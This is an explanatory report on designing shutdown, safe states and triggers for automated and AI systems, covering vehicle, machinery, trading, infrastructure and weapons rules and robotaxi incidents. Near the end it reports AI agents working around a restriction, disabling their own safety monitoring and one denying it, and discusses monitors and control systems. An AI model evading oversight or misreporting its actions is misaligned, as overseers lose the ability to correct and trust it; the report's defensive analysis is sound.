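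The vehicle must perform the manoeuvre in two situations. The first is a failure that prevents it from driving. If a fault does not significantly compromise its performance, the vehicle only has to respond safely and may continue. The second is reaching the edge of its "operational design domain", the set of conditions that its maker defines and designs it for, including rain, fog, light and time of day. The vehicle has to recognise when these conditions no longer hold, so it must stop if the fog becomes too thick, even if it is working properly. It must also aim to stop and reach the minimal risk condition after a traffic accident.

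This idea would also work well for the water network. The agent's builder could specify the ranges of demand, tank levels and sensor coverage in which it had tested the agent, and have the conventional controller take over outside those ranges, even if nothing appeared to have failed.

The regulation also requires the vehicle to let passengers request a minimal risk manoeuvre, the same controlled stop that the vehicle can initiate itself. The vehicle must let them out once it is stationary. If the manufacturer's safety design includes a remote operator, that person may also request the manoeuvre but may never drive the vehicle. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using its remaining capability.

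The restart rule for fully automated vehicles is looser than the one for cars with drivers. A vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition when its self-checks "or/and" an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, so self-checks alone are enough. This keeps the vehicle from blocking a road while it waits for a person, but the check can be wrong because the software that performs it may have the same fault as the software that failed.

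China has taken a similar approach in a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, published in July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a car whose human driver fails to take over must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver must remain free to intervene, and can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. Vehicles that do not need a driver follow similar steps but may also stop in a safe area.

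### The UN rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind. Because countries belong to different treaties and approve vehicles in different ways, there are two texts, with largely the same technical content.

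Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for autonomous vehicles, does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Another law firm, Sidley, analysed the draft and considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the regulation into law, although American regulators may still draw on it (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

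The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, will allow one country to recognise another's approval of a vehicle, but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027. Until then, manufacturers have to rely on Regulation No. 157 or on national and EU rules.

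Both new texts replace the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, the texts distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person ready to take over, from features that do not. If a feature needs a fallback user and nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must move to the mitigated risk condition automatically.

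The requirements specify when a vehicle has to reach that condition but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to a proposal for the accompanying guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes.

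This freedom lets the vehicle respond to its surroundings, but it makes a bad stop harder to identify. In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, the engineering society SAE noted that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. They would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when necessary. A car that stopped on a level crossing could therefore count as a success in the figures. In a separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued that vehicles with and without a fallback user should both have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

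The new rules depend mainly on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. Regulation No. 157, by contrast, specifies ten seconds and 4 metres per second squared. Under the new rules, a manufacturer must choose and defend such figures, much as a provider must choose and defend a safe state under the EU AI Act.

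### Machinery

The EU's new rules for industrial machines, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replace the 2006 Machinery Directive and, as corrected after adoption, apply from January 20, 2027. The safety requirements in Annex III cover machines whether or not they use AI, and include some provisions for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes as the machine learns.

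A fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither must a reasonably foreseeable human error. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once the stop command has been given. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

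The 2006 directive required a machine under wireless control to stop automatically if it no longer received correct signals. The new regulation requires instead that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. For most machines that will still mean stopping, but it might be safer for a crane holding a load over a walkway to finish lowering it, and the new wording allows that.

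A mobile machine that a driver controls remotely must still stop by itself if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a time the manufacturer chooses. The absence of the validation signal is enough to stop the machine, just as a loss of air pressure in the brake pipe is enough to stop a train.

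The regulation still requires an emergency stop on every machine except hand-held ones and those where it would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop has to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible, and the other requirements for it resemble those in ISO's standard.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks in a quarry, also need a supervisory function. It sends a remote supervisor information about the machine and an alert when a dangerous situation is present or impending. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The regulation prohibits the machine from running when the supervisory function is inactive, so it must stop if that function is lost.

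A supervisor who cannot see the site should not restart a machine there, so the restriction on starting is easy to defend. Applying it to stopping is harder to justify, because a supervisor who has just lost the camera picture may have the best reason to stop the machine. Stopping it then depends on the emergency stop on the machine and its automatic protections.

### Trading

The closest thing in current law to a mandatory kill switch applies to algorithmic trading, in which programs place orders without a person approving each one. In the EU, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade this way to have "kill functionality". As an emergency measure, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to, including orders from its traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients.

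To do this, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It can then cancel the orders of one faulty program and leave the others running. Few AI agents leave an equally clear record of what they have started, and without one an operator may have to choose between stopping everything and stopping too little.

Article 12 covers only orders that have not yet gone through. If a faulty program has already bought too many shares, the firm still owns them after cancelling its remaining orders and loses money if the price falls. Cancelling can increase the risk if some of those orders were meant to offset earlier trades. The same regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. That is close to a safe-state requirement,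 although it protects the market more than the firm.

Staff can trigger the kill function, so it does not have to start automatically. Compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Automated controls must also block or cancel any order priced outside set limits before it leaves the firm, and further limits apply to an order's value and volume. The firm must count how often a strategy repeats, and after a set number of repetitions the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Alerts from real-time monitoring must reach staff within five seconds of the event.

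The American counterpart, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. It requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. The broker or dealer must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so a client cannot loosen them. The rule does not mention a kill switch. It protects the market by blocking individual orders, and the rest of the firm's trading can continue.

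Exchanges can also interrupt everyone at once. The American market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 share index with its closing level on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | If it happens before 3:25 p.m. | If it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (level 1) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (level 2) | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
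| 20% (level 3) | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A separate mechanism, limit up-limit down, keeps trades in individual shares within a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

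These thresholds are public and nobody has to approve the halt, so a dispute about whether conditions are bad enough cannot delay it. The circuit breaker halts trading whatever caused the fall, whether a faulty program or alarming news, so it will sometimes interrupt a market that is working properly. Regulators accept this because closing a market for a quarter of an hour is usually tolerable. Shutting down one pump in a water supply might also be tolerable, but shutting down the whole network would not be.

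### Infrastructure

The guidance closest to the water company's situation is a set of non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment in places such as water networks, power grids and factories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published the principles in December 2025.

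The last of the guidance's four principles covers oversight and failsafe practices. The agencies use "failsafe" to mean that an AI system should fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations. This is stricter than the usual engineering definition, which leaves open whether the operation continues. Handing control to the conventional controller would meet the guidance, but shutting down the agent would not if that also stopped the pumps.

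The guidance prescribes no time limit or particular trigger. It advises operators to add the ways AI can fail to their existing safety procedures and incident response plans. The agencies say people should remain responsible for decisions that affect safety, and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions for this kind of equipment. Under this advice, a language model could suggest how to schedule the pumps, but should not decide whether the pressure is too high to continue.

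This leaves the water company with a clear aim but few details, so it must work out for itself how long the network can run on the conventional controller and whether staff can still operate the valves by hand if that controller also fails.

### Weapons

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to be able to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

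The trigger is therefore a departure from what a person intended, which can occur without any component failing. The directive gives no fixed timeframe because it depends on the commander's intentions for each operation. Designers still have to turn those intentions into limits the weapon can check, such as a map boundary and a time when its permission expires. An expiry time is useful because the weapon stops if nobody renews its permission, even without communications.

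Ending an engagement is often the cautious choice, but a system that defends a ship against missiles may put the crew in danger if it stops. The directive has a category for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can monitor and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including after a failure. More generally, the interface has to show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

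Seeking operator input instead works only if the weapon waits safely and the operator can answer. A drone cannot receive instructions over a jammed radio link, so its designer still has to decide what it does when no reply comes. For cars, Regulation No. 157 requires a stop if the driver has not responded after a wait. Directive 3000.09 is also internal policy, and the military controls its review and waiver procedures, so outsiders have no right under it to demand a stop.

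### How the sector rules compare

The table sets out the main provisions. "None stated" means that the rule gives no figure or standard for timing.

| Rule | What starts the interruption | Required end state | Time limit | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No response to a takeover demand; severe failure | Standstill where risk is lowest | Manoeuvre starts after at least 10 seconds, or at once in a severe failure | Override the system, with exceptions |
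| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Failure that prevents driving; leaving the design conditions; an accident | Standstill in the safest possible place | None stated; braking aims at no more than 4 m/s² | Request the same manoeuvre as a passenger |
| EU machinery regulation | Stop command; for remotely driven machines, also a fault or lost signal | No hazardous situation; usually a stop | Emergency stop as quickly as possible; signal timeout set by the maker | Use an emergency stop; supervise autonomous mobile machines |
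| EU trading regulation | Staff; automated limits | Orders cancelled, without disorderly trading | Cancellation immediate; alerts within 5 seconds | Trigger the kill function; re-enable a disabled system |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | An order that breaks a preset limit | Order refused; other trading continues | Before the order enters the market | Supervise and adjust the controls |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | Index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | Trading halted | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Nothing, for the halt to take effect |
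| CISA guidance | Failure of the AI system | Critical operations continue | None stated | Oversee the AI and take safety decisions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Engagement cannot stay within the commander's intentions | Engagement ended, or paused for input | Set for each operation | Activate and deactivate functions |

Automated shutdown comes closest to being sufficient under the rules for circuit breakers. Rule 15c3-5 also relies on automatic blocking, but it requires human supervision of the controls. In both cases the interruption is narrow or brief, the trigger is a number that everyone can check, and stopping rarely endangers anyone physically. Shutting down an AI agent seldom has all of these advantages.

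The rules for vehicles, machinery and EU trading firms require both automated protection and a human stop, and do not accept one as a substitute for the other. The human stop also usually leads to a controlled outcome. For example, when a passenger asks a driverless shuttle to stop, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre rather than cutting power.

CISA's guidance requires the critical operation to continue rather than stop. The vehicle rules partly require this too, because the car has to keep steering and braking until it is at rest, and a system that has failed completely cannot do that. The manufacturer therefore has to give the vehicle enough independent capability to finish the manoeuvre. The water network has to keep operating for longer than a few seconds, so the conventional controller must run it for as long as the agent is out of action.

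## Choosing the safe state

Whichever rule applies, the designer usually has to decide which state is safe, and most later choices depend on that decision. Turning the system off is often not enough to make it safe, though the option is appealing because it is easy to build and check. The record of driverless taxis, which already stop themselves on public streets, shows this limitation.

### What a stop would interrupt

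The work starts with a list of what the system does from moment to moment, and of the harm that would follow if it stopped at each point. One answer for the whole system is usually too coarse. For the invented water agent, part of the list might look like this:

| What the agent is doing | If the pumps stop | If the settings freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping steadily by day | The tanks begin to empty | Little changes for an hour or so |
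| Filling the tanks overnight | The town starts the morning with less water in reserve | The tanks eventually overflow |
| Changing from one pump to another | The town relies on the tanks | Both pumps may run at once, or neither |
| Feeding hydrants during a fire | Firefighters may lose pressure | Pressure may drop as firefighters draw more water |

The designer then chooses one of roughly five responses for each row. These partly overlap with the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act.

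**Slowing down** means letting the agent act less often or in smaller steps. The service continues, and people have more time to notice mistakes. This is useful when something looks odd but nobody knows what is wrong. It does little good when the agent's decisions are plainly wrong, because it only delays the bad outcome.

**Removing a capability** takes away one tool, account or valve and leaves the rest. If a single tank's sensor fails, the agent can lose permission to control that tank and keep running the others. This works only if the designer has given each capability its own permission.

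**Holding the last setting** needs no second system and copes well with a brief interruption, such as a lost message. It relies on the last setting having been good and on conditions staying much the same.

**Handing over to a fallback** keeps the service running longer, but only if the fallback works and can take over from wherever the agent stopped.

**Halting** requires the least of a system that has failed. It is the right response when continuing to operate is the danger, but the system stops providing its service.

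Designers often arrange such responses as a ladder. One real ladder appears in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024), then General Motors' driverless taxi company, filed with California's utilities regulator. It ranks the car's condition by how much driving ability remains:

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Carry on until the end of the shift |
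| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the secondary system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

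On this ladder, an abrupt stop in traffic is the last resort, for a car that can do nothing better. But the ladder covers faults in the car, and the software in a car without faults can still misjudge a situation. Cruise had separate rules for what to do after a collision, and those rules led to its worst accident.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

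The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis is part of the Cruise filing, traced the second movement to a wrong diagnosis. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the collision software located her at the side of the car. The software would have triggered an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but it classified a side collision as less severe and called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software ruled out stopping there and the car drove on.

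A different safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body held back the car, its wheel-speed readings diverged, and the mismatch put it into a degraded state. A camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout the 8.8 seconds between the impact and the car coming to rest.

Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed. Fail-safe usually refers to what a system does when something fails, so by that definition the car had nothing to respond to. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls such problems functional insufficiencies and argues that designers must account for them as well as for defects. On his reading of the reports, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet before reaching a "minimal risk condition".

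Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should not have moved without their approval. That seems right, and the reason applies well beyond cars. If the car had stayed put after a real side collision, it would have blocked a lane until someone looked at the video, whereas pulling over after a misdiagnosed frontal collision injured a person further. When a response depends on a diagnosis, the designer should consider how much harm each option would do if the diagnosis were wrong, and prefer the one that would do less.

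### When a whole fleet stops

Having a driverless car stay where it is whenever its system is uncertain can cause problems when many cars do so at once. This happened in San Francisco two years after the Cruise crash, when the same uncertainty affected hundreds of cars in one afternoon. The Cruise crash alone might suggest that staying in place is always the safe choice.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion. The company had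 introduced the confirmation step when its fleet was smaller.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from a fleet of 800 cars. If each car sends one request every half hour, about 27 arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If the lights go out and each car sends one every ten minutes, 80 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, there are more requests waiting than cars, which in practice means that nearly every car is standing still.

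In a filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the car after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Requests began to run well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

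SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to be counting stops rather than individual cars. It also reports that Waymo declined at a March 2026 hearing to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A designer would most want those durations, because the total of 1,593 stops counts a two-minute pause the same as an hour-long blockage.

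The city presents its evidence in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher who called the company about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a third car to make room for other crews. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold.

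The agency found 42 separate reports about driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the cars. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service stops new trips, but the cars already on the road still have to drive somewhere. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately.

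Koopman told Newsday (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This second change lets cars drive on in some cases where they would have waited, which should ease congestion but relies more on the car's own decisions at the intersection.

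Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026, when driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads. Firstpost reported that at least 100 stopped. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Some stopped on ring roads, where other vehicles ran into the back of them. One passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

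Baidu's service returned to parts of the city in August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by early September the company had not published the cause or its fixes, so Baidu has not confirmed the explanation about the cloud platform. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, covers that kind of failure by requiring the car's own system to handle the situation if communications are unstable or remote help fails.

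Smaller episodes have continued. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car cannot wait indefinitely because waiting uses up the battery, and once the battery is flat, the car cannot move aside. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

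### Whether a stationary car is still safer

A good argument for stopping a faulty car is that it could kill someone if it kept moving, whereas blocking a street is a nuisance. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it carries 25 times as much at 50 km/h as at 10 km/h, and none at a standstill.

The incidents give this view some support. Wuhan's police reported no injuries, although about a hundred cars stopped on busy roads and some collisions followed. Waymo and the city mention no collision with a stopped car in their filings about the power cut. In the Cruise crash, the car made the victim's injuries worse by moving, and the dragging ended when it stopped. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would not have driven on after the impact without investigating.

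This evidence is still weak because none of these accounts compares injuries per stop with injuries per kilometre driven with the same fault, as a fair test would. They also omit harm away from the scene. For example, the city's filing records the ambulance's 40 minutes but not what happened to the patient.

Stopping is probably the best choice for a single car that can no longer drive reliably. The argument is much weaker for the fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan. As far as the accounts show, most of those cars could still drive but lacked an answer from a person or a link to a server, so they could have moved out of the way first. Dozens of cars stopped by the same trigger can also close a district, whereas traffic can pass a single stationary car. The designer of any widely used agent therefore has to consider what happens when every copy takes the safe response at the same time.

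### What a software agent needs before it halts

An agent that works only with software has no momentum, but halting it can still leave a task half done. For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers might send a bank transfer for each invoice, then mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier. If it halts after the transfer but before marking the invoice, its successor will find the invoice still marked as unpaid and pay it again.

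Within one database, engineers solve this with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. No single transaction covers a bank, a ledger and an email service, so the designer has to specify how to complete or reverse each step. An order can be cancelled and the supplier can return a payment, but nobody can recall an email the supplier has read. Irreversible steps should come last, after the agent has finished every other step that could fail.

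Whoever takes over from a stopped agent needs a record of what it did. The agent's program should log each step before taking it and log the result afterwards. An entry with no result marks a step that may or may not have taken effect. If that step was a payment, the person taking over knows to check with the bank before paying again. The log has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Perez found that none of the legally binding stop rules he surveyed fully specifies what an operator must preserve.

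Stopping the agent safely also involves revoking its keys and ending its sessions, since some of its effects can otherwise continue after the halt. Whether to do this before or after the agent finishes its current work depends on why it is stopping. If its server needs a restart, the agent can take a minute to finish the current invoice before losing access. If someone suspects that it is sending money to the wrong account, its access should be revoked first, because finishing its work would give it time to send more. A separate program or a person then uses the log to settle the unfinished work. The two cases correspond to a controlled stop and cutting the power, except that here the controller may itself be at fault.

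### Fallbacks that work without AI

If the fallback for an AI model is a second AI model, both may fail on the same input, as two copies of any software may. They may also depend on the same cloud service, or come from a developer who has to withdraw both on the same day. A fallback without AI avoids many of these shared causes of failure. A controller with fixed rules is also easier to test, because engineers can list its possible responses.

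Perez proposes AI-independent fallbacks as part of wider reforms. The first layer aims to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system, and the second provides safeguards in case the stop fails. He argues that failure is normal in complex, tightly coupled systems and that the law should plan for it. Businesses have a more immediate reason for fallbacks. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown of AI models could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it.

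The fallback plan only needs to preserve the essential service, not the improvements that AI adds. A water company, for example, has to maintain pressure, drinking water and a reserve for fires, but it can do without the cheapest pumping schedule for a week. Limiting the fallback in this way makes it smaller and cheaper.

A fallback system still costs money, because the company has to buy it, connect it to its own sensors and keep people who understand it. Less visible problems build up over time. The town may add a housing estate without anyone updating the old controller's limits, and operators who have not worked the valves by hand for three years become slow at it. An idle fallback can break without anyone noticing, so it needs regular use. Each extra connection to the pumps also gives attackers another way in.

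People can act as the fallback, but only for as many tasks at once as there are people available. A company that plans to have staff take over from hundreds of agents could end up with a queue of confirmation requests like the one in San Francisco.

For some tasks, such as driving a taxi across a city, a fallback that uses fixed rules instead of AI cannot do the whole job. It has to do something simpler, such as steering the car to the kerb, and the designer accepts that the service will stop. Stopping is harder to accept for a water supply than for a taxi service, but water companies can fall back on the kind of conventional controllers that ran their pumps long before AI.

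### The safe state for the water network

The water company can now compare its three main options. The figures here are illustrative. The pumps deliver about 700 cubic metres an hour, which matches average demand. Demand falls to 300 at night and rises to 1,200 at the morning peak. The town's tanks can hold 6,000 cubic metres and are half full when the agent fails.

Stopping the pumps abruptly risks the ten-bar surge and a burst main. A gradual stop avoids the surge, but the town then depends on the 3,000 cubic metres of water in its tanks. That supply lasts a little over four hours at average demand, or two and a half at the morning peak, and less if there is a fire.

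**Holding the last setting** works for longer. At night the pumps deliver 400 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, so the tanks overflow after seven and a half hours. At the morning rate of demand, the tanks lose 500 cubic metres an hour and run dry after six hours. Both times assume the last setting was sensible. If the agent failed by closing the wrong valve, holding the setting keeps that valve closed.

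**Handing over to the conventional controller** has no such time limit. The controller starts the pumps when the tanks fall to a set level and stops them at a higher one. It responds to demand without predicting it, so it wastes some electricity. Pumping this much water against five bar of pressure takes about 140 kilowatts with pumps that are 70% efficient, or roughly 3,400 kilowatt-hours a day. If the controller uses 10% more than the agent and electricity costs €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, each day on the fallback costs about €67 extra.

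That small cost is the strongest argument for the third option. The company can hand over whenever it doubts the agent, because an unnecessary handover wastes only €67 a day. It could not stop the pumps that readily, because each stop would leave a town with only a few hours of water.

If the controller starts from its default settings at handover, the pumps and valves may jump to new positions and cause the surge the design was meant to prevent. The controller should therefore track the actual positions while it stands by, start from those positions at handover, and move to its default settings over a minute or more. It also needs its own power supply and sensor connections, and the equipment must ignore any settings that arrive from the agent after the handover.

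The conventional controller is still the wrong answer to some faults:

| Fault | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| One message arrives late | Hold the last setting briefly, then hand over |
| The agent sends absurd settings, or its developer withdraws the model | Hand over at once |
| One tank's sensor fails | Remove the agent's control of that tank and run it from a second sensor |
| A main bursts | Isolate that section, slow its pump gradually and keep the rest running |
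| The water source is contaminated | Stop pumping from that source gradually and use clean reserves |
| An intruder controls the conventional controller too | Disconnect both and have staff run the pumps by hand |

Contamination reverses the usual priorities, because continuing to pump would send contaminated water into every home. The intruder is the hardest case, because the company can't trust any automatic response if the attacker can reach the equipment that carries it out. It therefore needs working hand-operated valves and enough trained staff to reach them before the tanks run dry.

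## Deciding what triggers the shutdown

The water company can hand over to its conventional controller with little disruption, but it needs a trigger to determine when. The trigger can produce a false trip, which is a shutdown when nothing dangerous was happening, or a missed trip, which is a failure to shut down when necessary. A more sensitive trigger usually produces more false trips and fewer missed ones. Because an AI agent acts so often, even a very accurate trigger can produce many false trips.

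### Four kinds of trigger

**A hard limit on a measured quantity** triggers the shutdown when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. The water company might cut off the agent when the pressure falls below three bar or rises above seven. The limit applies whatever the cause, so it also covers failures that nobody foresaw, as long as they push the reading past the threshold.

A limit on a measured effect can trigger a shutdown only after the effect has begun. The surge in the water main develops within four seconds, so a pressure limit might react only as the pipe bursts. The designer can therefore also limit the agent's commands, for example by refusing any that would close a valve in under a minute. This works before the equipment moves, but only against commands that are dangerous on their own. It would not stop an agent from draining a tank over six hours with commands that each look ordinary.

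Software agents raise the same problem. In a July 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough when a model works unattended for hours or days. In one example, a model spent an hour looking for a way around a restriction so that it could upload its work, whereas earlier models had given up. A limit on a running total, such as blocked attempts per hour or the net change in a tank's level over a day, might catch some of these cases.

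Hard limits can also cause false trips, because sensors are noisy. Suppose the random error in a pressure reading follows a bell curve. A limit three standard deviations from the normal value would trip on 0.27% of readings, or about 8,500 times a year at one reading every ten seconds. If the company installs three sensors and requires two to agree, false trips fall to about 70 a year, provided the sensors' errors are independent. A single faulty sensor then can't trip the system or prevent it from tripping.

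**Departure from known operating conditions** triggers a shutdown when conditions around the agent go outside the ranges its builder tested. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles use this kind of trigger. The trigger can act before the agent makes a mistake, but it does not detect bad decisions in familiar conditions.

The ranges are hard to choose because often only a combination of values is unusual. Demand of 900 cubic metres an hour is normal at eight in the morning, but at three in the morning it may mean a burst main. Still, the company can set cautious ranges at little cost. If five quantities each leave their tested range for one hour in a thousand, at different times, the agent is out of action for about 44 hours a year. At the earlier illustrative cost of €67 a day, that adds about €120 to the electricity bill.

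**A missing "still healthy" signal** from the agent triggers a shutdown. Engineers call the signal a heartbeat and the device that waits for it a watchdog. The watchdog can detect a crashed program, a cut cable or a model that its developer has withdrawn. Because it reacts to the signal's absence, it works even if the failure has also disabled whatever should have raised the alarm.

Late messages are the usual cause of false trips here. If one message in a thousand is late and the watchdog trips every time, it will trip about 3,150 times a year. Waiting for three late messages in a row would add half a minute, but would almost eliminate these trips if the delays were independent. In practice, a busy network tends to delay several messages together, so the benefit is smaller.

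A heartbeat sent by a separate part of the program can also continue while the model is stuck or producing absurd settings. Tying the signal to the work itself is better, for instance by requiring each command to include the time of the readings it is based on.

Monitors need a heartbeat as well, because a monitor that has stopped working looks like one with nothing to report. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company has since built to track and stop the models in its research infrastructure. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the infrastructure refuses all requests for model output that depend on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control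 Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Under this design, one fault in Control Room can halt a great deal of research at once. That is probably acceptable for a laboratory, which would mostly lose time and money. A water company could accept it only if it had a fallback ready to run the pumps.

**A model that judges another model's behaviour** reads the agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. It can detect things that no sensor measures, such as a plan to use an account without permission, and can sometimes do so before the agent acts. This matters most for software agents, which have few physical quantities to measure. The monitors described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that they need roughly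 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor.

A judging model can make mistakes that are hard to predict. It may share the agent's blind spots, especially if the two models are similar, and text written by the agent may mislead it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. CISA advises against leaving safety decisions to language models, so the water company should use a judging model only in addition to fixed limits.

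The table shows how the four triggers would respond to some faults in the invented water network.

| Fault | Hard limit | Known conditions | Missing signal | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Only after pressure or levels drift | No | Yes, within seconds | No, because there is no output to read |
| The agent orders a valve to slam shut | Yes, if the limit covers commands | No | No | Probably |
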